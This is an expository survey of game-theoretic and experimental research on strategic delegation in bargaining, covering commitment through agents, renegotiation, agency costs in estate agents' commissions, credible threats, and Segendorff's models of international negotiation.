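In Dewatripont's 1988 model, a firm signs a contract with its union to discourage a competitor from entering the market. The competitor sees the contract and decides whether to enter. The union can then offer the firm a new contract, but by then the firm has private information that affects its profits. The union doesn't know what the firm would accept, so the two may keep the original contract even when replacing it would benefit both. The contract can therefore keep the competitor out.

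Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) considered contracts that principals announce publicly and may then secretly rewrite. The agent then learns something that affects the payoffs and may quit. If the agent stays, both sides act at the same time. Whether the public contract has any effect depends on how the sides respond to each other, for example whether an aggressive move makes the opponent more aggressive or makes it back off, and on whether one side's actions help or harm the other.

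This is less reassuring for a negotiator than it may appear, because in their model the parties rewrite the contract before the game begins. The buyer in the ultimatum game is most tempted to rewrite it during the game, after the seller has asked the high price.

Bensaid and Gary-Bobo (1993) allowed the principal and agent to renegotiate after the opponent had moved, but assumed they couldn't freely transfer benefits to each other. In the game with two prices, the buyer undoes the threat by offering the agent part of the gain from accepting. If the buyer can't share that gain, the agent may have no reason to agree.

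### Keeping the principal in the dark

Gerratana and Koçkesen answer that the principal may not know what the opponent has offered. If a buyer can see whether his agent accepts but not which price the seller asked, the contract can depend only on whether there is a deal. They show that this restriction can help the buyer.

In their argument, applied to the prices used here, the agent takes over the buyer's gain from the deal and pays the buyer 5 after accepting an offer or 0.5 after refusing one. If the seller asks the low price, the agent accepts, pays the whole gain of 5 to the buyer and breaks even. If she asks the high price, accepting would bring in 1 and cost 5, so the agent refuses and loses only 0.5.

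After the seller asks a high price, the agent would like to renegotiate with the buyer. If the agent accepted the offer and paid the buyer 0.75, both would do better than if the agent refused. But the buyer has only the agent's word that the price was high. If it was really low, the agent already owes him 5 and is trying to pay only 0.75. The buyer therefore rejects the proposal, the threat to refuse a high price remains credible, and the seller does better to ask the low price. A buyer who insisted on hearing every offer himself would lose this protection.

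It doesn't protect every kind of threat. Gerratana and Koçkesen compare the ultimatum game with one in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. The first player chooses left or right, and the second sees the choice and responds. If both go left, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go right, these payoffs are reversed, and if they go different ways, neither gets anything. The second player would like to use an agent who always goes right, so that the first player has to go right too.

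For this to work, the agent must pay the principal 2 for going right and at least 3 for going left. If the first player goes left anyway, the agent can offer the principal 2.5 whatever happens. That is more than the 2 the principal would otherwise receive, so the principal can accept without knowing what the first player did. The agent then goes left and loses 1.5 instead of 2. The first player can foresee this and goes left from the start.

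The buyer in the ultimatum game can't tell whether a new contract is a good idea until he knows the price, but in the game of left and right, the agent can find an offer that is better for the principal in every case.

### When the opponent can talk to the agent

The opponent can also try to change the agent's incentives by making the agent an offer. In *Commitments with Third Parties*, Green (1992) modelled a principal who first signs a contract with an agent, after which all three parties can bargain without restriction. In that model, the principal never does better than by negotiating alone.

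According to Green, a principal can benefit from an agent only if the principal can cut off communication, either between the agent and the opponent or between the agent and the principal. Schelling's absent board of directors is an example of cutting off communication between agent and principal. The principal benefits from being unable to call the agent back, so the benefit disappears if the two can still talk by phone.

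Green also finds that a contract can help only if a better bargaining result sometimes leaves the principal or the agent with less. The tough contract meets this condition. It pays the agent 0.5 if the buyer gains 0, 0 if the buyer gains 1, and 0.5 if the buyer gains 5, so the agent has a reason to prefer no deal to a small gain for the buyer.

The opponent can exploit such a contract by offering the agent a second one. Suppose the seller asks the high price and offers the agent 1 to accept it. The agent accepts, because refusing would pay only 0.5. The seller keeps 4, instead of the 1 she would get from the low price. The buyer gains 1 but has already spent 0.5 on drawing up the contract, so he ends up with less than if he had hired nobody. A principal who relies on a tough agent therefore needs a way to prevent both side deals and renegotiation.

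### What happened in the laboratory

In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) tested delegation in an ultimatum game. Depending on the treatment, a delegate could act for the proposer, who makes the offer, or for the responder, who accepts or refuses it. Sutan and Vranceanu explain in *Lying about Delegation* that the delegate's pay came on top of the money the players were dividing, so the principals didn't have to give up any of their own money to use one.

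Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they chose to or had to. In theory, they had no use for a commitment, because making the only offer already put them in a strong position. Sutan and Vranceanu suggest that responders may have found it harder to blame the proposer for an unfair offer, or may not have wanted to punish the delegate.

Responders with secret contracts got a smaller share than those who played for themselves, which was even less favorable to the theory. Katz's result suggests that a secret contract should make no difference unless the game already has more than one Nash outcome, and Koçkesen and Ok's suggests that it should help. Fershtman and Gneezy attribute the smaller share to proposers expecting delegates to be more willing to accept tough offers. In terms of the game with two prices, the proposers assumed that the agent's contract was weak.

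Koçkesen and Ok agree that the results don't fit the existing theories well, but they don't consider the experiment a test of their own. They say it defined contracts differently than they did and didn't let the player who delegated choose to play in person. If a responder has no choice about using an agent, the proposer can't infer anything from seeing one. The experiment still shows that using an agent whose contract is secret can make a negotiator look weaker.

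Proposers also don't always gain from using agents. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) had principals hire agents who competed for the work. Responders got significantly higher offers when principals had to use these agents than when principals made the offers themselves. The researchers concluded that the outcome can depend on the agents' contracts and on how much power responders have to refuse.

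These experiments involve one offer and one reply. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, studied something closer to an ordinary negotiation. They asked why people bargaining face to face in laboratories nearly always reach a deal while real negotiations often break down, and answered that real negotiators are usually agents.

*On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022) describes an experiment in which the buyer's value and the seller's cost were private information. Before the talks, the principal had two minutes alone with the agent and set a binding limit on the price. The agent then went to a separate room to bargain. Some agents received a fixed fee and others a commission.

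When principals negotiated face to face, 6% of the talks failed. When they sent agents and could instruct them only once, about 15% failed, mainly because of the price limit. How the agent was paid made little difference to the failure rate. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from a better price, but principals compensated by giving them stricter limits.

This fits the theory's prediction that strict limits can prevent deals when the principal doesn't know what the other side would accept. Predictions about changeable instructions were less accurate. In another treatment, principals and agents could consult four times, which gave principals more opportunities to soften their demands. The share won by the side with an agent grew, although one might expect it to shrink if flexibility undermines commitment. But the consultations may have helped in other ways, because principals could also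 pass on advice and respond to what the agents had learned.

A principal's instructions can influence an agent even without a financial incentive. The 2022 experiment used an ultimatum game in which the agent had no stake in the result, with 40 online participants recruited for each version. Some principals suggested an offer, and others set an upper or lower bound. Agents moved their offers towards the principal's number in each case, and treated a bound much like a suggestion if it left them room to choose. Responders knew which kind of instruction the principal could give but not the number, and the lowest offers they would accept were similar in every version.

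The opponent may also be unable to verify that there is an agent. Sutan and Vranceanu tested this with 255 participants at a French business school. A proposer had 200 units to divide and could let a delegate choose whether to offer the responder 80 or 30. The proposer could also make the decision and falsely claim to have delegated it. A proposer who lied successfully kept 160, gave the responder 30 and paid the delegate 10 for taking the blame. A proposer who admitted making the decision offered 80 and kept 120.

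A substantial number of proposers lied, although many were honest and 20% of the delegates refused to go along with a lie. Responders accepted low offers more readily when proposers could make such claims. This is a problem for any theory in which an agent's mere presence is informative, because principals may be able to fake that presence.

The table gives the theoretical predictions for the game with two prices, assuming that only the buyer can delegate, agents are cheap and the seller can't bribe them.

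| | Nobody can change the contract | Buyer and agent can change it at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sees the contract | Low price: the buyer gains by hiring a tough agent | High price: the buyer gains nothing from an agent |
| Seller sees only that there is an agent | Either price, but the low one if she infers that only a tough agent was worth paying for | High price if the buyer can see her offer; if he can't, the low price is also possible |

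## What does a human negotiator's self-interest cost the principal?

A seller who deliberately hires a tough agent chooses how the agent's aims differ from her own. But agents also have aims that no principal would choose, such as higher pay, less work and credit for the deal.

Economists usually describe the cost of these differences in terms that Jensen and Meckling introduced in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). If both parties pursue their own interests, the agent probably won't always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the sum of three amounts:

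- Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and constraining the agent. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules as monitoring, as well as observation.
- Bonding costs are what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct, or on making sure that the principal gets compensation for bad conduct. An estate agent might buy insurance that pays clients who lose money through the agent's mistakes.
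- Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the best ones for the principal.

Jensen and Meckling focused mainly on managers who run companies that other people partly own, but they pointed out that the same problem exists in governments, unions, universities and the property market. They also argued that some residual loss is compatible with efficiency. If a seller spends 2,000 checking her agent's work and gets 500 more for her house as a result, she has reduced the residual loss but increased her total agency costs.

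In a negotiation, monitoring can also weaken a commitment. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's argument, the buyer's threat is credible only while he doesn't know what the seller has offered his agent.

### A commission of 3%

Suppose an estate agent earns 3% of the price of a house. If the agent persuades a buyer to pay an extra 1,000, the client keeps 970 and the agent gets 30. An evening of phone calls could easily be worth it for the client but not for the agent.

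Suppose the house would sell for 300,000 today. Each extra week of the agent's work would raise the price, but by less than the week before, and would cost the agent 200 in time and expenses.

| Extra week of work | Rise in price | Agent's 3% |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | 300 |
| Second | 8,000 | 240 |
| Third | 6,000 | 180 |
| Fourth | 4,000 | 120 |
| Fifth | 3,000 | 90 |

The agent stops after two weeks and sells the house for 318,000. A client who could do the same work at the same cost, and didn't mind waiting, would continue for all five weeks and get 331,000. After paying the commission, the client keeps 308,460 instead of 321,070, a residual loss of 12,610.

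A higher commission raises the price here, unlike in the earlier Nash bargaining example, where a plain commission made no difference because bargaining took no effort. At 10%, the agent gains at least 300 from every week and works for all five. But the commission is 33,100, so the client keeps only 297,900, less than with the 3% agent who stops early.

The client does better by paying the agent 10% of only the part of the price above 225,000. The agent still works for five weeks and earns 10,600, which leaves the client 320,400. The agent is better off too, with 9,600 after costs instead of 9,140.

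To set the threshold, though, the client needs a rough idea of what the house is worth. If the market falls and nobody will pay more than 220,000, the agent earns nothing. Agents who dislike that risk will want higher pay, and agents who know more than their clients about local prices can argue for a threshold lower than necessary.

### Do estate agents get more for their own homes?

Estate agents who sell their own homes keep the full gain from a higher price. If commissions make agents accept offers too soon, they should hold out longer when the house is theirs. Levitt and Syverson tested this in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008), using nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area, about 3,300 of them by agents selling their own homes.

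Real estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for the features in the data. The gap was wider where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients. Levitt and Syverson concluded that agents use what they know to convince clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, which is more than the agent's entire 3% commission. An agent who got the client that extra money would earn only $333 more.

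Other explanations are possible. Agents' own homes may be better in ways the data doesn't record, such as having a new kitchen. Agents may also be under less pressure to sell than a client who is moving for a new job. In that case, they would wait longer and get a higher price for their own homes even if they served their clients perfectly.

Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, tested the first possibility by using the text of property listings to control for differences between homes. In the working-paper version, Liu, Nowak and Smith found in a conventional comparison that agents in Phoenix and Atlanta sold their own homes for 3 to 4% more. The premium disappeared when they included the listing text. They concluded that earlier studies had left out important information about the houses.

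This is a good reason to doubt that clients lose close to 3.7%. The Phoenix and Atlanta sales don't directly overturn the Chicago estimate, but the premium there was about the same as in Chicago before the researchers controlled for the listing text. However, agents usually write the listings, and if they write better ones for their own homes, controlling for the text may also remove some of the effect of their extra effort.

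A commission gives agents an incentive to stop early, but the cost to clients is much less certain. Agents who depend on recommendations may keep working after the commission alone no longer makes it worthwhile.

### Motivating an agent and committing one

In the house example, the threshold of 225,000 only reduces what the client must pay to motivate the agent. A threshold close to the likely price would also act as a commitment, because the agent would have no reason to sell for less. Cai and Cont studied how a seller should combine these two uses of a minimum price.

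In this model, the seller offers the agent a fixed payment, which can be negative, plus the commission on anything above the minimum. As before, she can't see how hard the agent works or how burdensome the agent finds it. The agent does this work before meeting the buyer and learning how much the buyer values the good. The model assumes that the buyer can see the contract, that nobody can change it, and that the agent can't hide money or collude with the buyer.

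Let z be the minimum price, s the buyer's valuation and r the share of the remaining surplus that the agent can win. If s is at least z, the price is

z + r × (s − z)

Suppose the buyer values the good at 100 and the agent can win half the surplus above any minimum price the seller sets. The price is 50 with no minimum and 70 with a minimum of 40. If more effort would raise the agent's share to 60%, these prices would become 60 and 76, so the effort would add 10 to the price without a minimum but only 6 with one. Cai and Cont call incentives and commitment substitutes because the more the seller relies on a minimum price, the less she gains from motivating the agent.

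A minimum price is also less useful with a better agent. It raises the price by 20 when the agent can win half the surplus, but by only 4 when the agent can win 90%. However good the agent is, the seller loses the sale if the buyer's valuation is below the minimum. She should therefore set a lower minimum for a more capable agent, meaning one who finds effort less burdensome.

In Cai and Cont's example where 39% of the talks fail, the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 950. The seller gives the least able agent a minimum price of about 390 and a 52% commission on anything above it. The most able agent gets a minimum of about 365 and keeps everything above it. The seller can afford this because she keeps the minimum price from each sale and charges the agent a fee for the job, like a franchise fee.

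As Cai and Cont put it in the published version, the less able agent has less discretion and weaker incentives. The incentives are weaker partly because the seller must pay more to get effort from someone who finds the work burdensome. She also has to stop able agents from pretending to be less able. An able agent who took the contract meant for a less able one would get the same pay for work he finds easier. The more effort that contract calls for, the more an able agent gains by pretending. The seller therefore asks for less effort from less able agents, which reduces the extra pay, called an information rent, that she must give able agents to choose the right contract.

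A minimum price reduces the rent further. In the example, the average rent falls from 14.4 to 4.3 and average effort falls by about three-quarters. The seller still earns much more overall, while the buyer's expected gain falls from 256 to 115. If the agent could win no surplus by bargaining, the best minimum would be 475, the same price the seller would choose if she sold the good at a fixed price.

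The result changes if the agent's effort goes into finding a buyer instead of bargaining with one. In that version of the example, the seller sets the same minimum price, about 317, for agents of every ability. A higher price makes each buyer more valuable to find, so average effort is 50% higher than with no minimum. Cai and Cont show that incentives and commitment are in general neither substitutes nor complements in this case.

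Cai and Cont wrote in 2001 that they knew of no empirical study showing that strategic delegation takes place. Their figures show how much a seller could gain from a well-designed contract if the buyer believed it.

### When the principal can take over

Presidents and company directors often send someone to negotiate but may decide to finish the talks themselves. Kosterina (2020), in *Delegated Bargaining*, models a principal who decides before every offer whether to use an agent and can't promise to keep using them. The opponent makes all the offers. The agent knows how burdensome an agreement would be to carry out, as a trade official may know how many jobs a treaty would destroy, but the principal doesn't. The agent benefits only from deals they make themselves, and may find a given deal more or less burdensome than the principal does.

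To see why an agent might help, suppose an agreement is worth 100 to the opponent and costs anything from 0 to 80 to carry out, with an average of 40. If the principal negotiates directly, the opponent can offer 40, which leaves the principal with nothing on average. Now suppose the principal could permanently hand the talks to an agent and the opponent could make new offers very quickly. The opponent would offer 80 immediately, because even an agent with low costs would refuse anything much lower, knowing that the opponent would take the refusal as a sign of high costs and soon offer more. The principal would gain about 40 on average.

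If the principal is less keen than the agent on the costliest deals, she can get this result only by committing to keep using the agent. Otherwise, after enough refusals, she would realise that the costs must be high and that the agent might accept a deal that was bad for her, so she would stop sending the agent. The opponent can foresee this, so the offers never reach 80.

Kosterina finds some equilibria with immediate agreement and others with delay. When there is a delay, the opponent typically opens with an offer that the agent accepts if the costs are low. If the agent refuses, the offers rise slowly, and the principal may take over at any time. The opponent is in no hurry because it might soon be able to deal with the principal directly. Any benefit to the principal from using the agent comes at the start of the talks.

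In the equilibria with a delay, the opponent does better when the principal's and agent's interests are closer. If the principal finds the deal much more costly than the agent does, the opponent must offer more before the principal is willing to leave the talks to the agent. The larger offer only covers the principal's higher cost, so she is no better off during the slow phase. The opponent may therefore prefer to face a loyal agent.

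Kosterina suggests that Iran's nuclear negotiations fit the model. The talks made little progress while the negotiators' preferences were close to the Supreme Leader's. A team more eager to agree took over after Hassan Rouhani became president in 2013, and the parties reached a deal in 2015. Much else changed during those years, so the example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

### Limiting what the agent can offer

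A principal who can't take part in the talks can still restrict the deals the agent may propose. *Delegated Contracting* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) studies a principal who approves certain menus of contracts in advance, such as lists of quantities and prices. The agent chooses one of these menus, and the opponent either picks a contract from it or walks away. Both the agent and the opponent have private information.

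Thereze and Vaidya compare this arrangement with one in which the principal could question both parties herself. They prove that she can get the same outcome through an agent only if the opponent would still take part and choose honestly after learning what the agent knows. This condition matters because the agent's choice of menu can reveal some of that knowledge. For instance, a supplier who receives a generous menu from a purchasing manager may infer that the company badly needs the goods.

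In one application, a purchasing department knows how useful the goods are but is too willing to spend the company's money. The company does best by giving the department complete freedom up to a cap on expected spending. Under some further assumptions about the supplier's costs, the company can instead set a maximum price for each quantity, such as 10,000 for ten laptops and 18,000 for twenty. These maximum prices are meant to stop the agent from overspending, whereas Cai and Cont's minimum price is meant both to restrain the agent and to put pressure on the opponent.

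Delegation sometimes costs the principal nothing. A manufacturer who sells through a dealer can earn as much as she would from the best possible auction between the dealer and the final customer, if she controls the resale price and offers to buy goods back. But if the agent and the opponent co-own a business and need to end the partnership, no set of menus can ensure that the partner who values the business more always gets it without an outside subsidy. A mediator who dealt with both partners could ensure this without a subsidy if their shares were similar enough.

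These results assume that the principal can enforce the restrictions and that the agent and opponent can't make a secret side deal.

### Lawyers who help both sides

Gilson and Mnookin begin *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) with a complaint that civil cases take years to settle because the lawyers who control them benefit most from litigation. They then argue that lawyers can also help clients cooperate when the clients don't trust each other.

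In their model, a judge divides $100 between two clients. Each client has some unfavourable information and can disclose or hide it. If one side hides information, the other has to spend $15 to uncover part of it. The table gives each client's gain in dollars, with the first client's gain first.

| | Second client discloses | Second client hides |
|---|---|---|
| First client discloses | 50, 50 | 15, 70 |
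| First client hides | 70, 15 | 35, 35 |

Each client does better by hiding information, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both disclosed it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the clients play it a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is for both to hide information every time.

Gilson and Mnookin's solution is for clients to choose lawyers with a reputation for cooperating and to reveal their choices before the case begins. A client who has chosen a cooperative lawyer can switch lawyers if the other side has not chosen one too. After that, nobody can change lawyers. Choosing a cooperative lawyer first is therefore safe, and if both clients do so, they get $50 each.

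This works because the lawyer's interests differ from the client's. If the other side will disclose everything, a client can gain $20 by hiding information. A cooperative lawyer won't hide it, because doing so would lose the lawyer a reputation that attracts other clients. The reputation acts as a bond, in Jensen and Meckling's sense, and makes the client's promise to cooperate credible.

In *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, Croson and Mnookin (1997) tested the idea on 86 Harvard law students. Each student chose a "lawyer" to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. One lawyer always cooperated, another never did, and a third followed a mixture of moves that the student set in advance. Two cooperative lawyers earned their clients $5 each, and two uncooperative ones earned them $3 each. If a cooperative lawyer met an uncooperative one, the cooperative lawyer's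 client got $1 and the other client got $7.

Forty students chose a lawyer once, and 17.5% of them chose the cooperative one. The other 46 knew that they could switch lawyers if they chose a cooperative one and the other side didn't, and 76.1% of them chose the cooperative lawyer. Cooperative moves made up 39.0% of moves in the first group and 80.4% in the second.

The second figure counts the moves that students chose initially. All nine students who were then given the chance to switch did so, six to the uncooperative lawyer and three to a mixture. With these switches included, about 64% of the moves in the second group were cooperative. That is still far more than in the first group, whose rate was close to the 42% in an earlier ten-round experiment without lawyers.

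The experiment is good evidence that people will choose a cooperative representative when it is safe to do so. But the "lawyers" were fixed rules that couldn't be broken, and every student knew exactly what they were. Real clients may not know a lawyer's reputation, and may find it expensive to change lawyers. Croson and Mnookin also note that not every lawsuit is a prisoner's dilemma. Their experiment couldn't show whether a real lawyer would turn down a lucrative client to protect a reputation for cooperating.

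## When is a threat made through an agent believable?

A threat made through an agent is believable if whoever decides whether to carry it out would want to do so once the opponent has refused. That person may be the agent, the principal or someone else.

The seller's own threat to smash the good unless the buyer pays 80 fails this test, because after a refusal she would rather sell it to him for 50. Suppose instead that she hands the good to an agent and promises him 5 if he either sells it for 80 or smashes it after a refusal, and nothing otherwise. The agent would smash it after a refusal, because he would earn 5 and lose nothing. Schelling describes this kind of arrangement, in which an agent's salary or reputation depends on carrying out the threat and someone else bears the further losses. The seller's threat becomes a warning when the agent makes it, because he would prefer to carry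 it out.

Before paying, though, the buyer should ask several questions:

- Can the agent smash the good without the seller's permission? If he has to ask her first, her preferences are the ones that count.
- What does the agent gain or lose by doing it? A payment of 5 isn't enough if he could be sued for more.
- Can the seller call him back or change his pay? After a refusal, she could offer him 6 to spare the good and still come out ahead by selling it for 50.
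- Does the buyer know about the arrangement? If he doesn't, he will refuse, and the agent will smash the good for nothing.
- Who bears the cost of carrying out the threat? If it falls on the seller, she has a reason to intervene. If it falls on the agent, he has a reason to back out.

One bad answer can be enough to make the threat empty.

Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of last clear chance, which concerns who had the final opportunity to prevent an accident. A driver who speeds up until he visibly can't stop leaves that opportunity to the other driver, who has to yield. Similarly, a seller who gives her agent irrevocable instructions leaves the buyer with the last chance to keep the deal from failing.

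### Leaving the agent little to decide

Once a threat has failed, both sides usually want to forget it. If the agent has to judge whether the opponent has broken the terms, everyone involved has a reason to find that he hasn't. Schelling therefore advises tying a threat to visible acts and clear limits, even if these are somewhat arbitrary. For example, it may work better to punish people for carrying weapons than for intending to use them.

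In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which helped to rebuild Europe, said it would give more aid to countries with especially sound policies and less to those without. But it hadn't settled how much each country would otherwise receive, and that amount was a matter of judgment. Nobody could have checked afterwards whether the agency had added or subtracted anything, so the announcement wasn't very convincing.

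Schelling also suggests dividing a large threat into smaller ones. A country that receives aid may not believe a threat to end all of it, because doing so would be so painful for both governments. A threat to make a small cut for each misuse of funds is easier to believe, and the donor can carry out the first few cuts to show that it will make the rest. For the same reason, a landlord may remove tenants more easily by shutting off the utilities than by threatening to evict them by force. An official who follows a schedule of small cuts needs much less nerve than one who must decide when to end a whole program.

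### People who carry out threats at their own expense

People care about more than money, so a threat that looks empty when judged by money alone may still be real. In *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024) asked pairs of players to divide 100 tokens by sending each other proposals. If they didn't agree, each received a fixed amount that both knew in advance. In two versions of the experiment, one player could respond to a failure to agree by triggering a "nuclear option", which devastated the other player's payoff and greatly reduced her own. Each pair played only once, so she couldn't gain a useful reputation by triggering it.

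Some players triggered the threat anyway. Players who faced the threat earned considerably less than players in a version without it, but those who held the option didn't generally earn more, and some lost money by using it. The option also led to more agreements, but mainly where the players would have earned at least as much in total by not agreeing. It did help its holders against especially tough bargainers, who became more willing to compromise when the holder visibly activated it.

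Nobody in this experiment used an agent, but the results suggest that an opponent may take a hot-tempered agent's threats seriously. The danger is that the principal will suffer the consequences if the agent loses his temper.

### How threats change the price

A believable threat can affect a deal even if nobody carries it out. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier bargaining theory to cases where the two sides can threaten each other. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) explains that the game has two stages. First, each side independently chooses what it will do if there is no agreement, and the two choices together set the disagreement point. The sides then receive the Nash bargaining solution for that point, so each chooses its threat for its effect on the final deal.

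In the running example, the price is (100 + s − b)/2, where s and b are what the seller and buyer get without a deal. Suppose the seller can threaten a smear campaign that would cost her 10 and the buyer 30. Then s is −10 and b is −30, and the price rises from 50 to 60. If the campaign would cost her 30 and the buyer only 10, the price falls to 40. In this game, where the two sides divide a sum of money, a threat raises the price only if carrying it out would hurt the buyer more than the seller.

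That seems to contradict Schelling's point that a driver can make another give way by threatening to smash a new car into an old one. But Schelling's driver makes a fixed demand, which the other driver can only accept or refuse. In Nash's game, the two sides still negotiate the price after choosing their threats, and someone with a lot to lose from a breakdown is under pressure to settle.

The buyer can make threats too. Suppose he can threaten a lawsuit that would cost the seller 40 and himself 20. If only he makes a threat, the price is 40. If both sides make threats, each would lose 50 without a deal, and the price returns to 50. Neither side gains, but both lose much more if the talks fail. If either side alone dropped its threat, the price would move by 10 in the other's favor.

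Nash showed that this kind of game always has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the same payoffs. But he assumed the two sides would carry out their threats if the talks failed. In the example, the seller would have no reason to spend 10 on a smear campaign after losing the sale. She would need some way to commit herself, such as an agent she has already told to run the campaign if the sale fails, and whom she can no longer reach.

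Abreu and Pearce argue in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* that the problem is less serious when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly. In their 2007 model, two parties negotiate while also affecting each other in other ways, as two countries do when they set their own pollution policies during treaty talks. The parties can sign a binding agreement at any time, and there is a small chance that either one is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan.

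In that model, a rational party can get almost as much as Nash's game predicts by imitating one of these stubborn types. The party demands the share that Nash's theory recommends, accepts nothing less, and carries out its threat in every period until the other side agrees. The opponent can already see the harm and only has to judge how long it will continue. An agent with a record of stubbornness might make the imitation more convincing.

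### Two nations and a shared benefit

A principal can also make a threat simply by choosing who will be in charge if the talks fail. Segendorff studied this in an essay called *Delegation and Threat in Bargaining*. Two nations each have one unit of resources to divide between a private good, such as health care, and a public good that benefits both nations, such as lower carbon emissions. A citizen's utility is

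V = t ln(1 − x_own) + x₁ + x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts the two nations spend on the public good, and x_own is the amount the citizen's own nation spends. The number t, between 0 and 1, measures how much the citizen cares about the private good.

In each nation, a principal, such as a decisive voter, chooses a citizen to negotiate for her. This agent, like most politicians, earns a fixed wage, so he cares only about the policy.

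Without an agreement, each nation moves resources to the public good until the last unit is worth as much to its decision-maker in either use. This happens when t/(1 − x) equals 1, so the nation keeps t for the private good. If both principals have a t of 0.2, each nation spends 0.8 on the public good. This is too little for their joint benefit, because neither counts the other's gain. If the principals negotiate for themselves, they count both nations' gains, so t/(1 − x) should equal 2 and each nation spends 0.9.

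Segendorff compares two ways of using agents. Under weak delegation, the agents can only negotiate, and if the talks fail, the principals decide what to spend. Under strong delegation, each agent also decides what his own nation spends if the talks fail. The table shows what happens when both principals have a t of 0.2.

| | t of each negotiator | Each nation's spending on the public good | Each principal's utility |
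|---|---|---|---|
| Principals negotiate for themselves | 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.3395 |
| Weak delegation | 0.28 | 0.86 | 1.3268 |
| No negotiation | None | 0.80 | 1.2781 |
| Strong delegation | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2227 |

Under both kinds of delegation, the principals choose agents who care more about the private good than they do. Such an agent bargains harder over what his own nation must contribute. But when both principals do this, they get less of the public good than they would like.

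Weak delegation still leaves both principals better off than no negotiation. A principal can always negotiate for herself, and she wouldn't sign anything worse than what would happen without a deal, so she can't do worse than that in equilibrium. Strong delegation removes this protection, because the agents also determine what happens without a deal.

A principal can gain by giving an agent this power. Suppose only the first nation does so. Its agent has a t of 0.5, so after a breakdown he would spend 0.5 on the public good, where his principal would spend 0.8. The second nation would then have 0.3 less of the public good. To avoid that, it agrees to spend about 0.92 while the first nation spends 0.69.

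The next table shows the two principals' utilities, with the first principal's listed first. (Segendorff gives the figures for cases where both make the same choice, and the other two follow from the same formula.)

| | Second principal negotiates for herself | Second principal sends a powerful agent |
|---|---|---|
| First principal negotiates for herself | 1.34, 1.34 | 1.10, 1.38 |
| First principal sends a powerful agent | 1.38, 1.10 | 1.22, 1.22 |

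Each principal gets more by sending the powerful agent, whatever the other does. But when both send powerful agents, each gets 1.22, less than if they had never negotiated. Segendorff compares this to a prisoner's dilemma.

The same ranking holds in Segendorff's other example, where the two principals have t values of 0.3 and 0.2. They send powerful agents with values of 0.69 and 0.58, and both would have been better off without talks. This happens whenever there is an equilibrium in which neither principal randomizes or chooses the most extreme agent available.

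The agent's threat that his nation will spend only 0.5 is credible as long as he stays in charge, because that is the amount he prefers. The principal, however, would want to overrule him. If both agents spent 0.5 after a breakdown, her utility would be about 0.86, and she could raise it to 0.98 by taking back control and spending 0.8. The threat therefore works only if removing the agent would itself reduce her utility by more than that gain of about 0.12. Segendorff gives the example of a population that could reverse a president's decision only through mass demonstrations and a political crisis.

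### How much power would a principal choose to give?

If powerful agents do so much damage, principals might prefer to limit their power. Segendorff's second essay, *Delegation of Bargaining and Power*, lets each principal choose both an agent and how much power the agent has, measured from 0 to 1. If the talks fail, the nation's spending is an average of what the principal and agent each want, weighted by the agent's power. For example, if the principal wants to spend 0.8, the agent wants to spend 0.5, and the agent's power is one half, the nation spends 0.65.

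Segendorff proves that each principal does best to give her agent full power, whatever the other principal does. More power improves the agent's position if the talks fail and worsens the other side's. A principal who is worried about an extreme agent can choose a more moderate one, whose idea of a good agreement is closer to her own, and give him more power to make up for the weaker threat. She can keep doing this until he has full power.

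Each principal would choose the damaging arrangement if she could, so the prisoner's dilemma isn't just a result of inheriting badly designed institutions.

Delegation doesn't always harm both sides. Suppose the first principal has a t of 0.3 and the second has a t of 0.7. In equilibrium, the second sends the most extreme agent possible, with a t of 1, but this agent isn't much more extreme than she is. The first principal does better than with no negotiation, although she would still prefer that both principals negotiate for themselves. If the second principal's own t is 0.9, the first does even better than that. In both cases, the second principal is worse off than with no negotiation.

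Segendorff also considers nations that set their agents' powers first, perhaps in a constitution, and choose the agents later. The nations still choose agents who care less about the public good than they do, and at least one nation still does worse than if both had represented themselves. An agreement to give agents little or no power would help, but the model doesn't cover how the nations could reach or enforce one.

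These results depend on the agents having fixed pay, on each side knowing whom it faces, and on a particular utility function, which Segendorff chose for its simplicity. The general danger doesn't require such precise assumptions. A negotiator who controls what happens after a breakdown can make a threat more effective, and both sides may want such a negotiator.

### A lawsuit that isn't worth bringing

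How a plaintiff pays her lawyer can determine whether her threat to go to trial is believable. Suppose she expects to win 20 in court, but the case would cost her 30. She would lose 10 by going to trial, so she should drop the case if the defendant refuses to settle. He knows this and offers her nothing.

Croson and Mnookin proposed a solution in *Scaling the Stonewall* (1996). The plaintiff pays the lawyer a nonrefundable retainer of 30 at the start, which covers the whole case. Going to trial then costs her nothing more and brings in 20, so if the defendant refuses to settle, she would rather continue than drop the case.

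If the defendant's own costs would also be 30, he stands to lose 50 at trial, so he would pay up to 50 to settle. The plaintiff would accept anything above 20. If they split the difference, they settle at 35. After paying the retainer, the plaintiff is left with a gain of 5, even though the lawsuit wasn't worth taking to trial.

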